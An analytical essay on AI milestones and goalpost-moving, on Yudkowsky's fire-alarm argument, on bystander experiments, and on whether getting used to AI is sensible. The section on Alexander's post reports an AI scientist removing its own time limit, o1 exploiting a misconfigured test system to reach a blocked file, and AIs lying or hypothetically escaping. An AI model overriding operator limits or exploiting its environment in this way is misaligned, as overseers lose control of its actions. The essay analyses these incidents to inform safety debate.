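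Another fallacy is to assume that what is hard for people is hard for machines. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", and Mitchell asks for whom. Charades is easy for people but hard for machines, because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. The third fallacy is to name things after the abilities we hope they have. When a program outscores people on a test called "reading comprehension", newspapers report that computers read better than humans, even if the program learned statistical shortcuts that work on that test.

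In Mitchell's history, researchers also raised their opinion of some tasks after machines failed at them. This weakens one argument for the goalposts view, that honest learners would sometimes have done so. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon thought that nothing of interest in cognition happened in less than a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognize your mother. Few researchers still believed that after decades of trying to make machines see and walk.

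Still, Mitchell's own list of hard things is out of date. In 2021 Mitchell described the skills needed for charades as "far beyond anything AI can accomplish today". Four years later GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test, which covers at least the linguistic part of those skills.

### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a replacement for the Turing test that was supposed to be harder to game. Its history is the best evidence for the view that milestones can be poor tests, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes that history in detail.

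The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Anyone can see that "it" means the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so it seemed that a program would have to know something about objects and containers.

Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. The test gives the program only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so simple tricks do no better than guessing. For example, a program that always picks the most recently mentioned noun will be right about one sentence and wrong about the other, and will average 50 percent. People score around 95 percent. Levesque also ruled out pairs that word association could solve. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it was going so fast"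 is unsuitable, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

In 2016 six programs entered the only Winograd Schema Challenge competition, and the best scored 58 percent on a preliminary set of pronoun problems. In May 2019, Kocijan and others reached 72.5 percent on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another team had reached 90.1 percent. The successful systems were language models trained on huge amounts of text and then on similar pronoun problems.

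Some people had expected this. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who had once guessed wrong about chess, emailed Ernest Davis, who was writing most of the schemas. He predicted that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would solve the challenge without solving the problem of understanding. That same year another researcher, Ed Hovy, said a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he did.

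Researchers still dispute how much the scores mean. Yanai Elazar and colleagues attributed the apparent progress to lax scoring, flaws in the sentences that gave away answers, and leakage from the models' training data. When they corrected for these, the scores of existing models dropped significantly. Another group had found such flaws in 2018, before any system did well, when it showed that word association could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. But a program that got those 37 right and guessed the rest would average only about 57 percent, so this flaw alone can't account for a score of 90 percent.

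Leakage is more complicated. Davis had published the schemas on the web, so a model might have seen the test sentences in training, in which case it should not get credit for answering them correctly. But a model might also have learned from text that people repair roofs and remove fallen trees. People acquire much of their common sense the same way, so it would be unfair to call that cheating.

Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had promoted the challenge, conceded with their co-authors that Hofstadter and the other critics had been right. They wrote that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence".

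### Telling a false summit from a moved goalpost

A false summit is a milestone that looked like the goal from a distance but turns out, for good reason, not to be it, as when a climber reaches an apparent peak and sees a higher one behind it. It can be hard to distinguish from a goalpost that someone has moved. In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there. Ptolemaic astronomers, by contrast, only added epicycles that explained each anomaly after the fact. By this standard, a critic of AI who proposes a new test and says in advance what passing it would show is doing better than one who merely explains why the last result didn't count.

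Three questions help assess someone's reason for dismissing a particular milestone. Was the reason available before the machine succeeded? Would it have been just as good if the machine had failed? Would it disqualify humans too?

Critics of chess as a test of intelligence differ in whether they doubted it before computers mastered the game. Eight years before Deep Blue won its match, McCarthy complained that chess programs relied on enormous searches. His complaint would have been just as good if Kasparov had won, and it doesn't apply to human players, who don't examine millions of positions per move. He thought mastering chess would still leave AI short of its goal. Hofstadter may have had a sound reason for no longer thinking that chess takes general intelligence, but he gave it only after Deep Blue's success.

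Some objections to Go as a test of intelligence are stronger than others. Langford wrote after AlphaGo's success had become news, but the facts he used about tree search were ten years old, and his point about exploration didn't depend on who won. His objection also doesn't count against people, who can explore an unfamiliar game well. The common complaint that AlphaGo could only play Go is weaker. Lee Sedol's mastery of Go wouldn't make him good at chess either, so the complaint must be that AlphaGo couldn't *learn* chess, but its successors could.

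The Winograd schemas support this view best. Hofstadter wrote his email when machines did barely better than chance, eight years before they beat the challenge. People also don't solve the sentences by training on thousands of similar ones.

Those who think the goalposts moved can reasonably reply that, with enough sceptics, somebody will have objected to every test in advance, and we remember the one who turned out to be right. A person who says of every test that some trick will solve it will never be wrong. The comparison with humans also isn't quite fair. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that evolution had encoded a billion years of experience in the human brain. If that counts as training, people learn much less efficiently than they seem to.

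Critics of this view can also say that the excuse becomes less convincing each time it is used. Someone who wrongly thought that chess, Go and the Winograd schemas required general intelligence may have had a good explanation each time, but they have also shown that they are bad at judging what machines can't do without it. They should be less confident about whatever they now think is out of reach.

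### How Chollet's better test has fared

Chollet avoided most of these criticisms by building his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some transformation, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old puzzles shouldn't help. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, to make the comparison between people and machines fairer.

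Language models' scores on these puzzles rose from 0 percent in 2020 to 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," Chollet wrote (quoted in Willison, 2024). He was partly vindicated, because language models that don't reason before answering still did poorly on the puzzles in 2026, but adding that one technique was enough to solve most of them.

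A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, and leading models approached human scores in about a year. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, which Chollet co-founded, came to suspect that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on so many similar puzzles that the models hardly needed to adapt to new ones, although the test was designed to keep such preparation from helping. The foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' own code for colours, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although its instructions didn't mention it. In December 2026, four teams in the foundation's competition passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Since they built their systems for the competition, this is also the kind of skill that Chollet says designers can produce by preparing a system for a test.

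ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that come with no instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the goal, and how to reach it. The foundation had described these aims in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two months before the release, and a preview was already out in July 2025, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The foundation had therefore chosen the new criterion before AI systems beat the old test.

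If a person finishes a level in h moves and the machine takes a moves, the machine scores (h/a)², up to a cap. Where a person takes 10 moves, a machine that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. At release, the best model scored 0.5 percent.

eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports critics' complaints that the scoring would produce low scores by design. They had a point. The foundation says people can solve 100 percent of the games, but it kept any game that at least two of ten testers finished, so an ordinary person might not finish them all. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the original standard for h was the second-best of ten players. By April the foundation was using a player nearer the middle, a change that favoured the machines. But even a player who needed three times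 as many moves as the standard would have scored 11 percent on a level, so the scoring can't explain the whole gap.

The gap closed in about six months. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the adapted setup, it used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 percent of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

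Both setups use the same model. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also keeps the model's unwritten reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent, from the adapted setup, with the 7.8 percent that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard one. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 percent and Astra's 62.7 percent, both from the standard setup.

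The adapted score seems closer to a fair comparison with people, who would also struggle if they forgot their train of thought after every move. The foundation had said in advance that it would not count help designed for the games, because a general intelligence shouldn't need any, but OpenAI's adapter isn't specific to these games. The standard score matters more for comparing companies' models with each other.

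Neither score measures cost. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, while the 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each.

ARC Prize admitted that it had wrongly expected people to keep their advantage in the number of moves. It called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call it AGI. It had already warned at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and Chollet had said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards it, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The executives who announced AGI that month were less careful. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nor Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, specified a definition or a test.

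The foundation is considering how to test "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation", which may be harder to defend. Every earlier version of ARC was supposed to be easy for people and hard for machines. Most people have never made an important innovation, so if the next version requires one, most people would fail it too.

### What five milestones add up to

Even if none of the milestones required general intelligence, reaching one can still be evidence that general AI is near. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance of general AI within 20 years, and a milestone had a 90 percent chance of being reached by now if general AI is that near and a 60 percent chance if it isn't, since many narrow systems could have reached it. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so reaching the milestone is weak evidence and raises the 10 percent estimate to about 14 percent.

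Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio. A belief of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, which become 1.5 to 9, or about 14 percent. It is reasonable to treat that change as minor. But if AI reaches four more milestones of the same kind, and they are independent, the odds become 1.5⁵ to 9, or about 7.6 to 9, which is 46 percent. Someone who treats each change as minor and goes back to 10 percent will miss a large total change.

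The figure is lower if the milestones are correlated. If one method is behind all five, then once it has passed the first test it will probably pass the others, whether or not general AI is near. If the chance of each later success is 0.95 when general AI is near and 0.85 when it isn't, each later milestone has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.12.

| Milestones passed | Belief if independent | Belief if correlated |
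|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 20% | 16% |
| 3 | 27% | 17% |
| 4 | 36% | 19% |
| 5 | 46% | 21% |

If the five milestones were one achievement measured five times, the belief would stay at 14 percent. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* compares the early successes of language models to a tennis player winning Wimbledon and then the US Open, which impresses us but doesn't make us expect the player to win the Tour de France. The models' tasks, such as passing the bar exam, were all things a qualified person could do in short steps without any background on the particular job.

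Real milestones seem to fall somewhere between the two columns. Search beat Kasparov, neural networks combined with search beat Lee, and language models solved the Winograd schemas and later passed the Turing test. A language model also beat ARC-AGI-3, but that test demands long exploration and revision, which the earlier ones didn't. That success is more like the tennis player doing well in a cycling race.

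In this calculation, learning that a test was poor means learning that 0.6 was too low an estimate of a narrow system's chance of passing. If the chance was 0.85, the ratio falls to 1.06 and one milestone raises the belief only to 10.5 percent. Hofstadter's argument about the Winograd schemas is a reason to raise that estimate, but the fact that a machine passed is not, because the calculation has already used it.

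By the same figures, the ratio for a milestone that isn't reached in time is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, so one failure outweighs three successes. Five independent successes and one failure leave the belief at about 17 percent. Mitchell's paper opens with one such failure, the self-driving cars that several companies had promised for 2020. Anyone using a series of milestones as evidence therefore has to list them before knowing which ones will be reached.

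## The view that gradual progress hides the approach of danger

A person can accept that chess, Go and the Winograd schemas were poor tests of intelligence and still worry about how easily people dismissed them. If AI approaches the dangerous transition in many small steps, and people find a good reason to stay calm at each one, they could still be calm when it arrives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known version of this worry in a 2017 essay. He argued that no event short of AGI itself will make everyone agree that it is time to act. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander added that even dangerous behaviour stops looking dangerous once a real AI has done it.

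### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Most fire alarms are false, so a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet Yudkowsky thinks people respond more readily to the alarm because it creates common knowledge: everyone knows that it is ringing and that the others know, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He uses "fire alarm" to mean a signal that makes it socially acceptable for everyone to act on a danger at the same time.

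In 2017 many people thought AGI was too far away for safety research to be useful, so in practice they were waiting for a sign that it was close. Yudkowsky argued that no such sign would come.

He argued first that people who don't know how to build something feel much the same about it whether it is fifty years away or two. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed project knows, and nearly everyone else, including most experts, knows less.

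Researchers tend to judge how far away advanced AI is by how hard their work is with current tools. Yudkowsky guessed that one computer science graduate could do in a week whatever the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. But work at the frontier will feel hard until advanced AI arrives, because nobody pays researchers well to do what has become easy.

Milestones don't settle the matter either. People are unsure how much thought each task takes, so the first impressive tasks machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. A sceptic can always reply that the task turned out to be easy, and will often be right. Yudkowsky thought this reply was mostly right about Deep Blue but not about AlphaGo. He took AlphaGo as a sign that fairly general methods would go further than expected, but said nobody knew whether a computer winning at Go meant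 that AGI was ten years away.

Yudkowsky looked at what leading researchers said would convince them that AGI was near. They wanted to see how to build it with current tools, to find that their work no longer felt difficult, or to be impressed by an AI in ways that still seemed magical. He argued that none of these would happen until AGI had more or less arrived.

Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of well-known researchers, who mostly agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and the other named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas. The Winograd prediction held narrowly. The two years ran out around the end of 2018, and a program passed 90 percent in November 2019. Yudkowsky was more interested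 in the silence, because he thought that people who struggle to say what is impossible in two years should not be confident about what is impossible in ten.

The essay combines two easily confused ideas, that people ignore the signs of danger and that there are no useful signs. To illustrate the second, suppose AGI needs one more insight, and each year there is a 1 in 20 chance that somebody finds it. The expected wait is 20 years at the start, and it is still 20 years after a decade without success. Someone who says "about twenty years" every year isn't ignoring any signs, and gradual progress isn't hiding any, because it gives no information about the date.

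But that person still has a strong reason to prepare. The chance that someone finds the insight within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If the signs are useless, people should prepare early based on such estimates. If the signs are there and people are ignoring them, making it easier to speak up might also help.

### Flight and fission

Yudkowsky's evidence that experts don't see breakthroughs coming is mainly historical. He cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew in 1903. Wright told the story in a 1908 speech, so it is probably true. But he made the prediction after a miserable season with a glider that produced much less lift than the brothers had calculated. That winter they tested wing shapes in a small wind tunnel, and their 1902 glider flew well. His pessimism lasted months, and a year before the first powered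 flight the brothers had good reason to expect success.

Outsiders knew far less, which fits Yudkowsky's point about the best-informed project. Still, the US War Department had been paying the scientist Samuel Langley since 1898 to build a flying machine, so some outsiders thought flight was close enough to spend money on.

Yudkowsky's other main example is the physicist Enrico Fermi. In 1939, three years before he ran the first nuclear reactor, Fermi was supposedly 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Leo Szilard, the source of the story, remembered it differently. He recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent isn't remote if it means that they might die of it.

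The number is the same, but Fermi doesn't seem blind to the danger. He gave it a sensible probability, and within weeks he and other physicists at Columbia were testing whether fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. So a few people raised the alarm more than three years before anyone proved that a chain reaction was possible, and a government acted on it, though slowly.

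Yudkowsky also mentions Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Rutherford was talking about bombarding atoms with particles, and he was right that this would never be a practical source of energy. His remark fits Yudkowsky's claim that experts judge the future by their present tools. The Fermi story is a weaker fit for Yudkowsky's claim that experts can't see what is coming.

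The larger problem is that Yudkowsky chose these cases knowing how they ended. Experts have also said for decades that fusion power was decades away, and they were right. Yudkowsky accepts this and claims only that a confident forecast of "fifty years" doesn't distinguish a technology that is near from one that is far off. But testing that claim would require a list of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out.

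Go gives him partial support, since Coulom's ten-year guess was far too long but Yamashita's trend line was nearly right. Yudkowsky would answer that somebody always turns out to have been right, but nobody knows beforehand whom to listen to. This is a good reply about individual experts but a weaker one about methods, because anyone can check how well extending trend lines has worked in the past.

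### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's claim about embarrassment rests on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room where smoke began to come in through a vent. Some students were alone, some were with two other participants, and some were with two actors who ignored the smoke.

Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. If three strangers had each acted as they would have alone, at least one would have reported it in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). Somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups, or 38 percent. Of the 24 people in all eight groups, one reported it in the first four minutes. Among students who were with two passive actors, only 10 percent reported it.

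Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, a state in which each person stays calm because the others look calm, though many are privately worried. It is less clear whether the students in the smoke-filled room were privately worried. Those who stayed told the researchers they had taken the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog. Two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Almost all denied that the others had influenced them.

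Yudkowsky thinks that people in this position are afraid of looking panicky. Latané and Darley favored the explanation that people read the smoke as harmless because those around them seem calm. If Yudkowsky is right, people who seem calm about AI are already worried, and a signal that makes worry respectable would let them show it. Such a signal won't help if Latané and Darley are right, because those people aren't worried yet.

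Surprisingly few direct follow-ups exist. *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021), a long reply to Yudkowsky, describes one, a filmed rerun. A woman alone soon got up to investigate, while people sitting with passive actors stayed seated, even though an alarm was also ringing. The researchers never wrote it up.

*Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (Kinateder and Warren, 2016) reports a more careful experiment, which used a fire alarm without smoke. It tested 150 people, half in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. Each person worked on a dull matching task, either alone or beside an actor, and the alarm went off after ten minutes. The actor either glanced at the alarm and carried on, or walked out. The table gives the results for the real room, calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

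| Company | Reported the smoke (1968) | Left when the alarm rang (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 17 of 25 |
| Two other real participants | 38% of groups | not tested |
| Passive actors (two in 1968, one in 2016) | 10% | 3 of 25 |
| One actor who left | not tested | 23 of 25 |

These results count against Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms. The alarm was loud and both people in the room could hear it, but one calm neighbour was enough to keep 22 out of 25 people in their places. The results also show that most people follow when a single person leaves, which the 1968 experiment couldn't show.

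The effect was weaker in the virtual room, where 6 of 25 people with a passive companion left. Participants' ratings of the danger they had faced didn't differ reliably with the company they had, and didn't help predict who left. This slightly favours the idea that company changes what people do more than what they believe, though participants gave the ratings after the experiment.

There is much more research on whether people help strangers. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that people helped less when others were present. The effect was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and it was weaker when the emergency looked dangerous, when the bystanders knew each other, and when they were real participants instead of passive actors.

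The British Psychological Society reported an earlier study by Fischer in which participants saw a man start to get violent with a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 percent of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6 percent of those who had company. When he was a large brute, 44 percent of those who were alone and 40 percent of those who had company went to help.

Studies of real violence are even more encouraging. According to *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a 2025 review, security cameras in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa recorded bystanders stepping in during just over 90 percent of public fights and assaults. This doesn't disprove the bystander effect on individuals, because if ten people are watching and each has only a 20 percent chance of stepping in, somebody will do so 89 percent of the time. *Bystanders and the Murder of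 George Floyd* goes further and concludes that the effect doesn't hold at all in dangerous emergencies. That is a slightly stronger claim than the one made by Fischer and colleagues, who found that the effect shrinks and in some cases disappears.

Yudkowsky can accept nearly all of this. He claims that the signs of dangerous AI will always be arguable, and the presence of others inhibits people most when the danger is unclear. A more serious difficulty for him is that the students had a few minutes among strangers, whereas people have argued about AI in public for decades.

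### Why nothing looks scary afterwards

Alexander made his argument in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten about two incidents in 2024 that had sounded like science fiction.

Sakana, a Japanese startup, built an "AI scientist" that designed small computing experiments, ran them and wrote papers about them. The papers were poor. But when an experiment ran out of time, the program edited its own code to remove the time limit. The programmer Jimmy Koppel found a mundane explanation. Nobody had tried to stop the system from changing its code, and it works by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix, so when the error was a timeout, the model removed the time limit.

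The other incident involved OpenAI's model o1, nicknamed Strawberry. Testers asked it to break into a protected file, but a mistake in their setup had put the file out of reach. The model found a misconfigured part of the testers' own system, used it to start a new copy of the test environment, and got the file there. OpenAI called this benign but said that it reflected elements of "power seeking". Alexander was less impressed, since the testers had told the model to hack and had left their own system vulnerable.

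Alexander argues that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it." Around 2010, he writes, it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users to achieve its goals, do things its makers never intended, edit its own code, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024, he argues, AIs had done all of these, and people shrugged each time. When a chatbot made things up, they called it a hallucination. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a reporter, they treated it as a funny bug. Alexander imagines a future in which everyone knows that AIs sometimes try to escape and copy themselves across the internet, and leaves the problem to the cybersecurity department.

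He adds that he can't say this reaction is wrong, but that it makes it hard to draw a red line. The evidence for each claim is different.

He is probably right that each dismissal was reasonable, at least as a judgement about malice, since neither Sakana's program nor o1 was plotting anything. But a behaviour can still be dangerous after a good explanation has made it unsurprising. Koppel describes a system that treats a limit set by humans as an error to fix. A much more capable system with the same habit and access to something important could do a lot of harm without malice.

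Alexander's claim about red lines is weaker. The warnings of 2010 were too vague, but people can write more specific ones. For example, someone could decide to be alarmed if an AI, on a task unrelated to hacking, gets past a restriction that its operators had seriously tried to enforce. Neither of his incidents would count, so if this happened later, nobody could honestly say it was the same as the Sakana incident.

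A line like this is still hard to maintain. After any escape, somebody will argue that the restriction must have been badly designed because it failed. To prevent that argument, the people who draw the line would have to say in advance how well they must test the restriction, and still care afterwards whether they had met that standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" describes how an organisation comes to accept a warning sign because no disaster has followed it.

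Alexander also notes that a single advance tends to feel like a trick, but after many advances, the people who dismissed each one seem to have been moving the goalposts. Alarming incidents can add up the same way, so someone who judges each one alone may never be alarmed. But Sakana's program and o1 both did whatever would get the task done, so the second case may add little evidence to the first.

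### Grace's reply

Katja Grace agrees with Yudkowsky that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious in public. But she thinks it slows them down rather than paralysing them, and that a shared alarm is rarely how people escape danger, even in a fire.

People often ignore fire alarms, as her collection of tweets from airports, hospitals and subway stations suggests. In 1979 ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals. She thinks that when alarms do work, it is usually for other reasons. They wake people, they make an unbearable noise, and in schools and dormitories people in authority get angry with anyone who stays. An alarm also gives nervous people a justification for leaving besides their own judgement.

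Grace describes an escalation instead of the alarm. Somebody casually asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person says yes, a third goes to look, and the group becomes more or less worried depending on what they find. One person who is willing to look silly makes it easier for the next. The 23 people who followed the actor out of the laboratory fit this account well.

Her historical examples follow the same pattern. Concern about the ozone layer began with a few scientists, and countries began banning the chemicals responsible after the US National Academy of Sciences backed those scientists in 1976. Biologists worried about early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms held the Asilomar conference on the risks, though some of their colleagues objected until the end. She could find no single moment in either case when worry became respectable. She thought AI was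 similar, since even without any alarm, the median machine learning researcher in a survey she helped run gave about a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Grace is also less sure than Yudkowsky that behavior in the smoke-filled room experiment is about fear. She suspects that she would find it just as awkward to leave a questionnaire if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window. Walking out of a group can look like a bid for the others to follow, and it is humiliating if nobody does. It also isn't obvious that the groups, rather than the people who were alone, made the mistake, since there was no fire and experimenters can't ethically use a real one.

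Grace's reply is convincing about literal fire alarms, and the laboratory results support it. But it mostly damages Yudkowsky's metaphor. He could drop the metaphor and still say that no AI event will produce agreement in time. One reader answered her this way, pointing out that Yudkowsky would probably agree that natural alarms are rare, and that Covid and the Chernobyl disaster show how badly things can go without one.

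Her examples are also easier cases than AI. The biologists at Asilomar were largely the people who would have to stop the experiments, and nobody had yet built an industry on them. The survey figure shows that researchers will state a worrying number in private, but not that they will act on it. She also concedes in a footnote that she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects that the moment when everyone acts together will come too late.

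She goes furthest beyond Yudkowsky in noticing that people design fire alarms. They decide how much smoke should set off the alarm and what everyone should do when it sounds, years before any fire, when being cautious isn't embarrassing. She suggests doing the same for AI by choosing measurable warning signs in advance and getting an authority to endorse both the signs and the response. Alexander's red lines would also need to be set in advance, with an authority endorsing them and the planned response.

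### What would count against the view

Yudkowsky's prediction would be wrong if, some years before AGI, an event led most researchers and governments to agree that AGI was close and that they should act, and people could then say so without embarrassment.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the best candidate so far for an AGI fire alarm. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an online explainer, notes that some people thought it had some of the characteristics of one, since public awareness rose and many more people began to pay attention to AI safety. But it also notes that AI has passed the benchmarks people once proposed as alarms without most people concluding that AGI was imminent. ChatGPT made worrying about AI much more respectable but didn't settle how worried to be, so it looks more like a large step in the escalation Grace describes than a fire alarm.

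Yudkowsky also allowed one exception to his claim that nothing would serve as an alarm for AGI, which was AGI itself. Even that now looks too generous, given the dispute in *Nature* over whether human-level AI is already here. If people can use a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI, the arrival of AGI won't work as an alarm either.

Alexander's claim would fail if an AI did something that frightened even the people who understood exactly why it had happened. His argument makes this sound nearly impossible, because in his examples understanding removes the fear. But the physicists who built the atomic bomb understood it better than anyone, and many of them were terrified of the damage it could do, which their knowledge made more vivid. Sakana's program and o1 did no damage, so those incidents can't show that people would dismiss an AI that had. If people become alarmed only after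 serious damage, though, the warning may come very late.

Grace's more hopeful account would be doubtful if the evidence of danger kept growing while concern stayed flat. It could also fail less visibly, if concern rose every year, as she describes, but more slowly than the danger. Nobody could be sure of this until afterwards, but there are earlier checks, such as whether people who named a warning sign beforehand act differently once they have seen it.

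## The view that getting used to AI is sensible

People also got used to electricity, cars and the internet, and few think they should have stayed amazed. Defenders of getting used to AI say that a technology becomes ordinary as people try it, learn its limits and fit it into their lives, and that astonishment mostly hinders this.

But "getting used to AI" can mean that people stop being surprised by it, or that they change their workplaces, laws and defences to cope with it. People stop being surprised easily, within months. The case for calm depends on whether they also make those changes.

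### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI belongs in a class with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but left people in charge. An interviewer for Persuasion (2026) questioned the word, telling Narayanan that anything on the scale of electricity feels "pretty abnormal", even if the change takes decades.

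Their argument is mainly about delay. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote to a machine learning conference, divides the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into products, early adopters learn to use the products, and organisations eventually rebuild themselves around them. The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners first put electric generators where their steam engines had been, and it didn't work. They took about 40 years to work out that they should bring power to wherever the work was and rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line. Narayanan thinks this last stage has not really started for AI, even in programming.

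If he is right, a laboratory milestone is a poor guide to when ordinary life will change, and it is reasonable to be unmoved by one. Some figures support him. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Narayanan's team also tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

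Accuracy and reliability are easy to confuse. Two AI agents can both score 70 percent on an ordinary benchmark even though one always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks and the other has a 30 percent chance of failing at any task. A company can safely give the first agent the tasks it succeeds at, but the second is nearly useless without supervision.

Narayanan also thinks too much awe leads people to make bad decisions. Someone who expects AI to replace them within a few years may stop learning and try to get rich quickly instead. If AI turns out to amplify human work, that person will have wasted what Narayanan calls perhaps the best time in history to build skills.

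### Altman's routine wonders

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is calm for nearly the opposite reason. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence, but he expects living through it to feel manageable because people adapt to almost anything. They quickly go from being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. "This is how the singularity goes," he wrote. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes." He compares progress to a curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

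Altman has an obvious commercial interest in people getting used to AI, since his company sells it and would have a harder time if the public were frightened of it. The Faster, Please! article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* is sympathetic to the idea of a gentle transition, but suggests that he was trying to make radical change easier to accept. It cites a Pew survey in which 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56 percent of experts.

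His interest doesn't make him wrong, and he is plainly right that people got used to ChatGPT. He also says the industry still has to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. But he has little evidence that people will cope with much larger changes. He relies mostly on the way workers found new jobs after the industrial revolution, which was far slower than the changes he predicts.

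Altman and Narayanan also give conflicting reasons for staying calm. Narayanan thinks that organisations need decades to adapt, but that AI's effects will take decades as well. Altman thinks that AI may soon do ten years of research in a year or even a month, but that society "adapts quickly". Anyone who believes Altman about the speed of AI and Narayanan about the speed of institutions should be quite worried.

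In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that people have adapted even to the AI systems they already have. He thinks they are used to AI only in the sense that they have found ways to mostly ignore it. They are busy, so they pick up a few easy uses, take those for granted, and don't notice how much else the systems can do.

### GPT-2 and the cost of false alarms

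OpenAI concludes that companies should release AI in small steps. People then use a weak system before a strong one and find its flaws while they still do little harm. Legislators get something concrete to regulate, and people who defend computer networks get some time to prepare. The alternative is for a company to improve its systems privately for years and then reveal them all at once. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this would be dangerous, and so do some of the people who disagree with them most.

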